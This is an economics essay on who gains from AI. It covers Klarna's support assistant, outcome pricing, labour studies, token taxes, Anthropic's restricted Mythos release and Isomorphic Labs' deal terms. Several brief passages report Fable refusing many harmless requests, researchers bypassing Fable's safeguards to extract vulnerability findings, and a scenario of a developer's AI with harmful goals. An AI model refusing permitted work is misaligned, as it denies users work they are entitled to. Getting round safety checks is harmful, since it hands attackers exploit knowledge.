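Agreeing on what counts as a result is difficult. Intercom counts a question as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, but some of those who leave will have given up. A careful buyer would also check how many customers come back with the same problem, so Klarna's claim of a 25% drop in repeat inquiries is among its more useful ones. Other vendors avoid the disagreement by charging for every attempt. The business software company Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the problem was resolved.

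When token prices fall, customers who buy tokens save money at once, but a seller that charges a fixed price per result keeps the saving until a competitor undercuts it.

This could make the arrangement attractive to a model developer. If OpenAI charged Klarna 50 cents for each resolved question instead of 7.5 cents for tokens, it would keep about 49 cents after computing costs, or a third of the value instead of 4%. Klarna would still save a dollar per question compared with an outsourced agent.

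But Klarna would have little reason to agree. If the assistant resolved all 27.6 million conversations, Klarna would pay $13.8 million a year at 50 cents each, compared with about $2 million if it paid by the token. The difference would pay for a large team of engineers, and an open model would cost even less. The small shop would pay $12,000 a year at the same price, and might be glad to. A developer can therefore charge by result where customers cannot easily build the product themselves, or where no other model can do the work. Many small companies cannot easily build their own customer-service assistant, but other models can almost always handle the easy questions.

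OpenAI has said that it wants to move in this direction. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, set out the plan on 18 January. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described how the company had added subscriptions, a free tier with advertising and usage-based APIs, and expected new models to follow as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, energy and financial modelling. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created", in the passage that Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* quotes. (IP is intellectual property, such as patents.)

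Efrati put the idea more bluntly in the headline *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*. A licence of this kind would give OpenAI a share of what a customer earns from an invention, much like a royalty on a drug. Friar's examples, which don't include customer service, are all fields where one result can be worth millions and buyers may pay a lot for the best model. The statement gives no rates and describes an intention rather than a signed contract.

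### Developers that install AI themselves

Much of the vendor's 92 cents pays for connecting a model to a company's records and changing how the company's staff work. In 2026 the leading developers also began competing for that money. In May OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors led by the private equity firm TPG. The new company's engineers work inside client companies, where they find tasks to automate and build the systems to automate them. The same month, Anthropic announced a similar company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, aimed mainly at mid-sized businesses.

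The investors bring customers as well as money, because private equity firms own many companies that could use the service. If the service works, the investors gain both from their stake in the installer and from lower costs at the companies they own.

Installation earns developers fees and makes clients less likely to switch. It also gives developers information they need to charge by result. OpenAI cannot tell from API traffic whether a conversation saved a client $1.50 or $9.50, but an engineer who has seen the client's budget can make a good estimate. The developer could then set a price closer to what the work is worth to each client.

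Installation is slow, though, and needs many skilled people, so its margins are likely to be far below the 85% that Anthropic earned on its models. Consultants and software vendors can do the same work with any model, including an open one. If clients can also replace the model later, the developer will earn little beyond payment for the installation work.

### Whether shoppers and shops gained

Siemiatkowski promised in 2024 that the assistant would mean "better prices" for customers, but the saving was too small for them to notice. Even if Klarna had passed on the full $60 million, each of its 118 million active users would have received only about 51 cents.

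Klarna's revenue rose from 2.64% of the value of purchases in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.85% a year later, mostly because it was making more long-term loans, which earn interest, and selling some of them at a gain, rather than because it raised prices. Revenue from shops and advertisers fell from 1.64% to 1.56% of the value of purchases. Shops may have paid slightly lower fees, but the fall is worth about $30 million a quarter, far more than the assistant saves, so it must have other causes, possibly a shift towards larger shops or cheaper products.

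Customers may have gained more in time than in money. If each of the 2.3 million monthly conversations took 9 minutes less, customers saved about 4.1 million hours a year. At $10 an hour, that time is worth $41 million, as much as Klarna's own saving, but it doesn't appear in Klarna's accounts or OpenAI's revenue. The estimate is generous because easy questions probably took less than 11 minutes to begin with, and many customers do something else while they wait.

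*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimates how much users in the United States gain from generative AI. They asked people how much money they would need to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. For about 82 million adult users over twelve months, that comes to $97 billion of consumer surplus for 2024. The main developers had revenue of about $7 billion from these products, so by this estimate users received more than nine tenths of the value.

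People may name a higher price in a survey than they would accept in practice, and some of the value they report comes from help with paid work, which their employers may also count as a gain. The estimate covers people who use AI directly, many of them for free, so it provides little evidence about shoppers whose questions a company has chosen to have AI answer.

### Klarna's staff, its shareholders and the outsourced agents

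Klarna's employees received part of the savings. In 2024 Siemiatkowski told staff that their pay would rise faster if AI made the company more efficient, while the total wage bill shrank (Fortune, 2024). Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that pay rose by 60%. Klarna cut staff by not replacing people who left, and Klarna (2026) reports that its headcount fell by 49% between 2022 and the end of 2025. If both figures cover the same period, the wage bill fell by about 18%.

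Some of the increase in average pay comes from a change in who works at Klarna. Technical employees, who usually earn more, went from 36% of the staff in 2022 to 52% in early 2025, according to Finextra. An employee who stayed probably got a raise of less than 60%.

Some of the cuts credited to AI were ordinary cost cutting. Klarna's full-time staff fell from 5,527 to 4,352 during 2023, according to Banking Dive, before the assistant went live. Investors had turned against unprofitable technology companies in 2022, so Klarna would have had to shrink even without AI.

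Klarna's shareholders have seen profit improve, but not the share price. Klarna made an operating profit of $44 million in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $136 million a year earlier. In the third quarter, revenue grew 12% and Klarna again made a net loss, though a smaller one than the year before, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). By February 2026, the shares had fallen about 59% since the IPO (Fortune, 2026). A saving of $40–60 million a year is small compared with the $378 million Klarna set aside for bad loans in six months.

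The outsourced agents received none of this. They worked for Klarna's suppliers, so they were not entitled to its pay rises and are not counted in its headcount. Some will have moved to another client's account and some will have lost their jobs, but it is impossible to tell from Klarna's figures how many. The suppliers also lost the margin they had earned on the work.

Wider studies suggest that AI's effect on customer-service workers depends on whether it helps them or answers in their place. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The tool apparently spread good agents' habits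 to everyone else.

Workers can benefit from such gains or lose their jobs because of them. A company with a fixed number of questions to answer needs 13% fewer agents if each agent resolves 15% more. The good agents whose conversations trained the tool also lose some of their advantage, and they receive no pay for it.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to look for job losses. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline, and pay changed little. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could also have contributed, since they came at about the same time. The paper compares workers within the same firms to rule out such causes,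 but this cannot exclude all of them.

Danish records show much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, and found no significant effect on pay or hours. Users saved about 3% of their time, and only 3–7% of that gain reached their pay. The data come from the early years of chatbots, when most people used them as an aid, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an assistant handles two thirds of the chats. They are better evidence on who keeps a small productivity gain, and in Denmark workers kept little of it.

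### Taxing tokens

If workers lose wages and the gains go elsewhere, a government could tax the AI and pay the workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" to Axios in May 2025. Developers would pay the government perhaps 3% of the revenue each time they earned money from the use of a model, and the government would redistribute it. That October, Anthropic included taxes on computing or token generation in a list of policies to consider if AI disrupts the labour market.

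Metered access makes such a tax easy to collect. Providers already count every token to bill their customers, and a few companies make most of the sales. A tax office could audit them much as it audits fuel companies, without having to decide which employers had replaced workers with machines.

At 3%, the tax would raise only about $3.2 billion a year, assuming OpenAI and Anthropic keep earning the combined $27 billion a quarter they made in the third quarter of 2026. In the customer-service example, a company replaces $1 of American wages with 7.5 cents of tokens. The government loses about 15 cents in payroll taxes, and a 3% tax on the tokens recovers less than a quarter of a cent. The rate would have to be about 200% to make up the whole loss.

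Such a rate would drive customers away from the sales the government can tax. With a closed model, Klarna would owe 15 cents in tax per question on top of the 7.5 cents. If it ran an open model on its own computers, it would buy no tokens and owe no tax. Open weights therefore limit how much a government can collect from closed developers, as well as what those developers can charge.

A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would add 2.1 cents to the cost of the example conversation. That would raise the cost of the closed model by about 40% and make a hosted open model four times as expensive. The charge would fall most heavily on the cheapest models and on uses such as translation, which need many tokens and bring in little revenue. A charge set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this. It would also raise more money if developers moved to charging by result, because the taxable price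 would then be 50 or 99 cents instead of 7.5 cents.

Either version also taxes AI that helps people keep their jobs. The tool in *Generative AI at Work* uses tokens, as does an assistant that replaces human agents. A tax on profits or consumer spending would not penalise one way of working over another, but profits are easy to move abroad and, at the leading developers, have so far been small or negative.

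A token tax would also miss a developer's in-house use, since the developer sells no tokens to itself. A government could instead tax the chips or electricity that data centres use, which would reach in-house use and large companies running open models. But this would also tax the training of new models and all the ordinary computing in the same buildings.

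## Claude Mythos: selling a model only to selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic began supplying a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen, whereas almost any business could buy the models that Klarna and Cursor bought. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding exploitable software flaws, and Anthropic wanted companies to fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. The chosen firms also got a tool that their competitors could not buy.

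### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven outside partners in its Project Glasswing programme. They were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, partly through simulated attacks.

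Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 would cost $37.50, compared with $6 on Opus 5.5 later in the year. The free usage cost Anthropic little, since even at list price it came to less than 1% of second-quarter revenue.

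Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic publicly called too risky for general release, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not plan to sell that version widely, but it hoped to sell equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses.

### How access widened

About 150 more organisations joined on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

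A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

| Version | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 / $125, after free credits | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
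| Mythos 5, June | $10 / $50 | Selected Glasswing partners; from August, large customers through a code-scanning product |
| Mythos 5.1, September | $10 / $50 | A small set of vetted organisations; from October, security workers who passed a check |
| Mythos 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | Vetted security workers and life scientists |

Mythos 5.1 cost the same per token as Fable 5.1, based on the Fable price that Sacra lists, but far fewer customers could buy it. One version of Anthropic's documentation lists Mythos 5.1 as "invite only", and another lists it as "verification required". Both can be accurate, because Anthropic stopped relying on invitations in October and began taking applications.

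The equal price is evidence that Anthropic did not restrict access to raise its profit, since a company limiting supply for that reason would normally charge the admitted buyers more. Anthropic charged them nothing extra for the version with fewer safeguards, so any gain from restricting access did not come from a higher token price.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the October scheme's three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as confirming flaws and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply for it with an ordinary paid subscription and proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised simulated attacks, and only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and is limited to 25 users. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.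 Existing Glasswing members moved to this top tier.

Verified US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud from 30 November, as Anthropic announced.

### The government restricts Fable and GPT-5.6

The US government also restricted access, including to Fable 5, which Anthropic considered safe to sell to everyone. On 12 June, three days after that model went on sale, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

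The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure because several weaker models, including Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked ordinary customers' harmless programming requests more often.

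The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the White House asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The government approved a general release in early July, according to Mills, and everyone else could use GPT-5.6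 from 9 July.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was shut out | Every customer | Everyone except about 20 approved companies |
| How long | About 18 days | 13 days |
| Had customers already started using it? | Yes, for three days | No |
| What they could use meanwhile | Other Claude models, such as Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and older models |

OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, which explains that investors might value AI companies less if the government can delay their best products.

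### Did customers turn to open models?

KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than American models. The article attributes part of the increase to fear that the government might suddenly make American models unavailable.

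Some developers did feel that fear. The Information quotes developers and executives who said they were "burned" by building software on Fable just before it disappeared. Building on an open model would have avoided that risk.

But the suspension itself can't have moved much work to other models, because customers had used Fable for only three days and could return to Opus 4.8. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2, a strong open model, in mid-June, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi, and its chief executive said the benefit was lower spending on AI.

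Company payment data show a much smaller change. In July, 6.1% of businesses that pay for AI through Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid a service for running open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). That increase of about one business in 60 includes companies that switched because of price. The restrictions gave buyers a new reason to keep an open model available, but cost was probably the larger reason.

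### The reasons for restricting Mythos

Anthropic said it limited access to give defenders a head start, and the early results supported this reasoning. Within two months, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Some of the flaws Anthropic itself found with Mythos had survived decades of human review.

Software remains vulnerable until someone repairs the flaws found in it, and repairs were slow. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 97 of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

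The slow repairs support both sides of the argument. If maintainers had fixed only 6% of the reported flaws, giving everyone a model that could find the other 94% would have been reckless. But the slow repairs also suggest that defenders needed people to check and repair code more than a better model. Otto, editor-in-chief of the security site CyberScoop, reports that customers using the publicly available Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's code-scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did not need Mythos to do this, although those flaws may have been less serious and companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can.

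The head start was also short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By the end of June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on one security test while using about a third as many output tokens. Axios reported that two evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones in cybersecurity. A few benchmarks do not prove equal ability in real attacks, and OpenAI released its model with safeguards. Still, defenders seem to have had exclusive use of Mythos for about three months, perhaps less, and many flaws take longer than that to fix.

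Anthropic may also have restricted access because it was short of computing capacity. WaveSpeed quotes a leaked draft in which Anthropic described Mythos as expensive to run and in need of more work before a general release. The price fell by 60% when Anthropic began selling Fable to the public, which gives this explanation some support, but a price cut can also reflect a decision to sell more. Anthropic did not mention a shortage when it launched Glasswing. The evidence is thin, though Anthropic clearly was short of capacity by the summer, when it had to rent more at short notice and at high prices.

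Restricted access also makes distillation harder. In June, Anthropic complained to US senators about what it called the largest known distillation attack on the company, which it blamed on Alibaba. But preventing distillation was probably not the main purpose of the restrictions, because Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale as Fable after nine weeks. From then on, the restrictions mainly limited access to the security and biology answers that Fable refuses to give.

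### Who gained

Repairing software can benefit everyone who uses it. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and the Linux maintainers fixed them. Companies outside Glasswing got the same fixes as those inside. Other benefits of admission go only to the admitted firm.

| What an admitted firm gets | Who else benefits |
|---|---|
| Repairs to shared software | Everyone who installs the update |
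| Repairs to its own product | Its customers |
| Lists of flaws and methods for finding them | Others, if the firm shares them |
| Early experience with the model | Nobody outside the firm |
| Permission to sell services that use Mythos | Its clients, at the price it chooses |

The third row depends on the programme's rules. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, under pressure from lawmakers and others who thought it put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic replied that the partners had wanted confidentiality because they feared publicity would attract attackers. Banks with access have since passed findings to smaller banks without it.

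The commercial advantage of early access is easiest to see in companies that sell security. In an invented example, a simulated attack takes a specialist ten days and costs a security firm $15,000. A competitor with Mythos needs four days of the specialist's time and $500 of tokens, or $6,500 in total. It can charge just under $15,000 and keep about $8,500. Once other firms get an equally good model, they will undercut one another, and most of that $8,500 will go to clients through lower prices.

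Several Glasswing partners, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also reports that OpenAI ran a similar scheme, giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

The partners' advantage grew in August, when Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the security companies' customers would receive a suggested repair or a warning but could not prompt the model themselves. This spreads the security benefit to many more organisations, but also makes each security company depend on Anthropic's permission. Under the October rules, a firm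 needs separate approval for every product or service it offers to clients, and Anthropic does not yet allow products that let clients prompt the model.

Anthropic also sells a competing product, Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It ran on Mythos 5 from the day of the August announcement, while the partners' versions were still "coming soon". Cursor also faced competition from its model suppliers when they launched coding tools, but in this case Anthropic also vets the security companies before they can use its strongest model.

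Anthropic probably earned little directly from Mythos at first, because it gave out free credits and had few customers. The company gained a product, closer relations with the US government, and a reason for some of the world's largest companies to work with its engineers. It gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks, but its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter.

### What publishing the weights would have changed

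If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the admitted firms would have had no advantage over their competitors. A volunteer who maintains a small program could have rented the model from any host without applying for access. No government order could have switched off the copies that companies already had.

But attackers would have had the same model and could have removed its safeguards. More than six weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers still had about 1,500 reported flaws to fix. The damage to the public from attacks could easily have exceeded the savings from cheaper access, because Anthropic estimated that a single successful attack on some partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

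That comparison changes over time because, once other developers have released similar models, withholding one protects fewer people, while firms without access are still at a disadvantage. Publishing an old version of Mythos after maintainers had repaired most of the flaws it could find would be far less dangerous than publishing it in April. But it would also let competitors host a model that Anthropic might still be selling.

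### Marketing and power

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Fortune suggested in April that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic, which was reportedly preparing for an IPO. In June, Axios wrote that selective access gave Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", because they could earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers.

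The timing of Fable's release adds to the suspicion. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Seven days later it released Fable with new safeguards. It had filed confidentially for its IPO the week before. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* describes the launch as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact".

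Anthropic says it released Fable because its safeguards had become good enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so they may have improved quickly. The company also accepted drawbacks that a publicity campaign would not have required. Fable refused many harmless requests, and Anthropic had to keep customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which some customers disliked.

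Outsiders had strong evidence that the danger was real, and the publicity does not show that it was invented. Maintainers repaired the flaws, and two partners, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, publicly credited Mythos with finding far more than their usual methods could. A restriction can be both justified and profitable, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company keeps one for too long.

The complaint about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can decide which security firms get its best tools, and the US government takes part in the decision for the highest tier. A foreign company that tests power grids therefore needs the cooperation of both Anthropic and the US government, while an American competitor deals with its own government.

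Anthropic has responded mainly by admitting more people. The original list consisted of large companies, but by October an independent researcher could apply for defensive access. Anthropic also offered free scans to open-source projects. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and in June it argued that the government should block models only through a transparent legal process. But in October Anthropic still decided most applications itself, under rules it had written.

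### The case against delaying public release

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is more worried about what happens inside the developer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a delay widens the gap between the developer's own AI and what the public can use, and that the developer can meanwhile use its model to build a stronger one. If that process produced an AI with harmful goals, or one that served a small group of people, the decisive mistake would happen during the private research, and a safety check before public release would come too late.

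The essay adds that people outside the company learn what AI can do by using it. If outsiders have only older models, governments and independent researchers will react more slowly, and a few insiders will have abilities nobody else can match. The essay argues that a programme like Glasswing solves little of this, because access for selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. It advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its research and its own use of the model.

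The essay accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, though it considers the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos's level quite low. It says the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it would speed up competitors' AI research, partly through distillation. It still tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The conclusion seems too strong for that model. The essay mainly addresses global catastrophe, but attacks on hospitals or banks can do great harm without being global catastrophes. Maintainers needed time to repair serious flaws, and they would have had none if the model had been released in February.

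The argument about the developer's head start is more convincing. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos since 24 February, so they had a model of this class for 15 weeks before the public could buy Fable. During that time, Anthropic could use it to write software and improve its next models, while most of its competitors and customers could not. (A developer that never sells its best model would keep this advantage for much longer.)

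Anthropic has not answered the essay directly, but selling Fable and Mythos as two versions of the same model addresses part of the objection. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Outside security and biology, the public can therefore buy nearly the same abilities as the vetted organisations, but cannot buy any stronger model that Anthropic still uses only in-house.

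## Isomorphic Labs: using a model in-house and selling what it finds

Anthropic sold access to Mythos, but only to some customers. Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of Alphabet's AI lab DeepMind in 2021, does not sell access to its best model. It uses the model to design possible medicines, and drug companies pay it for the designs. The model's predecessors are the AlphaFold systems, and DeepMind gave away the best known of them. Alphabet's companies have tried open release, restricted access and in-house use within five years.

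AlphaFold models predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and the newer ones also predict how the protein fits with other molecules, including drugs. Most medicines work by attaching to a protein, so a company that can predict the fit needs to make and test fewer compounds in the laboratory.

### From a free database to a private system

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021. The licence on the weights ruled out commercial use until DeepMind dropped that condition in January 2022. DeepMind also put the model's predictions in a free database, so most users never had to run the model themselves. Isomorphic Labs says more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database.

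AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic developed together, followed in May 2024. They described it in *Nature* but released neither code nor weights. Outsiders could use it only through a website and only for non-commercial work. DeepMind said this balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic was using the model to look for drugs, according to a *Nature* extract in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Scientists complained that they could not reproduce the results, and DeepMind soon promised a fuller release within six months.

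Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024 and began giving the weights to academics who asked for them. Its request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits the weights to universities, non-profits, government bodies and similar organisations. These organisations may not use the model to do research for a company, pass the weights to anyone outside their organisation, or use the output to train a similar model. Google decides who gets access and puts a unique identifier in each applicant's files, which helps it trace violations.

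AlphaFold 3 is therefore not an open model in the sense used here, though headlines at the time called it open source. DeepMind has since moved the code to the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *AlphaFold 3* code page. A company can now build on the code, but it has to train its own weights. The terms for DeepMind's weights have not changed since November 2024, according to the reference list of *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026).

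In February 2026, Isomorphic described a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, and released no part of it.

| Model | What outsiders can get | May companies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Code, weights and a free database | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A website | No |
| AlphaFold 3, since November 2024 | The website and code, plus weights for approved non-commercial organisations | The code only, under its current licence |
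| IsoDDE | A 27-page technical report | No, but they can pay Isomorphic for designs |

### How good the private system is

IsoDDE improves on AlphaFold 3 most for the molecules least like anything in the training data, which are the hardest cases. In a public test of how small molecules sit in proteins, it got about half of these cases right and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

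IsoDDE also predicts how strongly a molecule will bind to its target. Isomorphic says these predictions are more accurate than standard physics simulations and take a fraction of the time and money. For antibodies, the proteins behind many newer medicines, it reports 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an open model.

All of these results come from Isomorphic, and nobody outside the company can reproduce them. Experts still took them seriously. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them.

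As an invented example, suppose a compound costs $3,000 to make and test, and a company makes one only when the model predicts a good fit. The company needs two compounds on average to get one that fits if half of those predictions are right, and four if a quarter are right. The better model saves $6,000 per compound that fits, or $6 million on a thousand of them, though real projects fail for many other reasons. That saving is small by the industry's standards. Drug companies agree to much larger payments because the model might help them find a medicine they would otherwise have missed.

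### Upfront fees, milestones and royalties

Isomorphic's contracts with drug companies include three kinds of payment. The partner pays a fee when it signs and makes milestone payments if a project reaches agreed stages, such as the start of a clinical trial or regulatory approval. If the drug goes on sale, Isomorphic also gets a royalty, which is a percentage of sales.

| Partner | Signed | Upfront fee | Maximum milestones | Royalty |
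|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| Novartis | January 2024 | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Merck | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes, at an undisclosed rate |

The Lilly terms come from Isomorphic Labs (2024) and the Novartis terms from Isomorphic Labs' announcement of the same day. Novartis also pays some research costs. In February 2025 it added up to three more projects on the same financial terms, according to Isomorphic Labs (2025).

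When it signed the first two contracts, Isomorphic Labs (2024) said they could be worth nearly $3 billion before royalties. Only the $82.5 million in upfront fees, less than 3% of that total, was certain. Anthropic took in $82.5 million about every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Dubach, a blogger, puts the ratio of announced value to upfront fees at 50 to 1, probably by counting the Novartis extension as another $1.2 billion. Without the extension, the ratio is about 35 to 1.

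Milestones and royalties are worth much less today than their maximums suggest. Suppose a drug would bring Isomorphic $300 million in milestones and 10% of $1 billion in yearly sales for ten years, or $1.3 billion in total. If one project in twenty gets that far, the average project brings in $65 million. If that money arrives in twelve years and investors want a 10% annual return, it is worth about $21 million now. This estimate is a little low, because some milestones are paid early, even on projects that later fail. But the calculation explains how a company can promise $1.7 billion and pay $45 million.

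The largest possible payments are very large, though. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Keytruda, a cancer drug from Merck (known as MSD outside North America), brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A 10% royalty on those sales would have been $2.5 billion. Keytruda's patents will expire, so Merck badly needs new cancer drugs.

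OpenAI has said it wants to charge by outcome in fields such as drug discovery. If it does, it will also have to wait years for most of the money, with a high chance of never receiving it.

### Why the partner keeps most of the sales

In the $100 example, a developer that used its model in-house did the whole task and kept $93. At a 10% royalty, Isomorphic would get $10 of each $100 in sales and its partner $90, because the partner does the rest of the work. Merck supplies data and pays for laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and marketing, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and takes its projects forward, while Isomorphic does the predictions and design, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). Much of the partner's $90 pays for that work and for projects that fail.

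Isomorphic can keep more if it pays more of the costs. Under the Merck contract, it can help fund development in return for a higher royalty. It also has its own projects in cancer and immune diseases. It would keep all of the profit from those, but it has to pay for the trials or find someone who will.

To fund this, Isomorphic raised $600 million from investors in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. The total of $7.7 billion is 93 times the upfront fees from Lilly and Novartis. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year. At the royalties in the example above, Isomorphic would need six successful partnered drugs just to return the money, which gives it a good reason to develop its own drugs.

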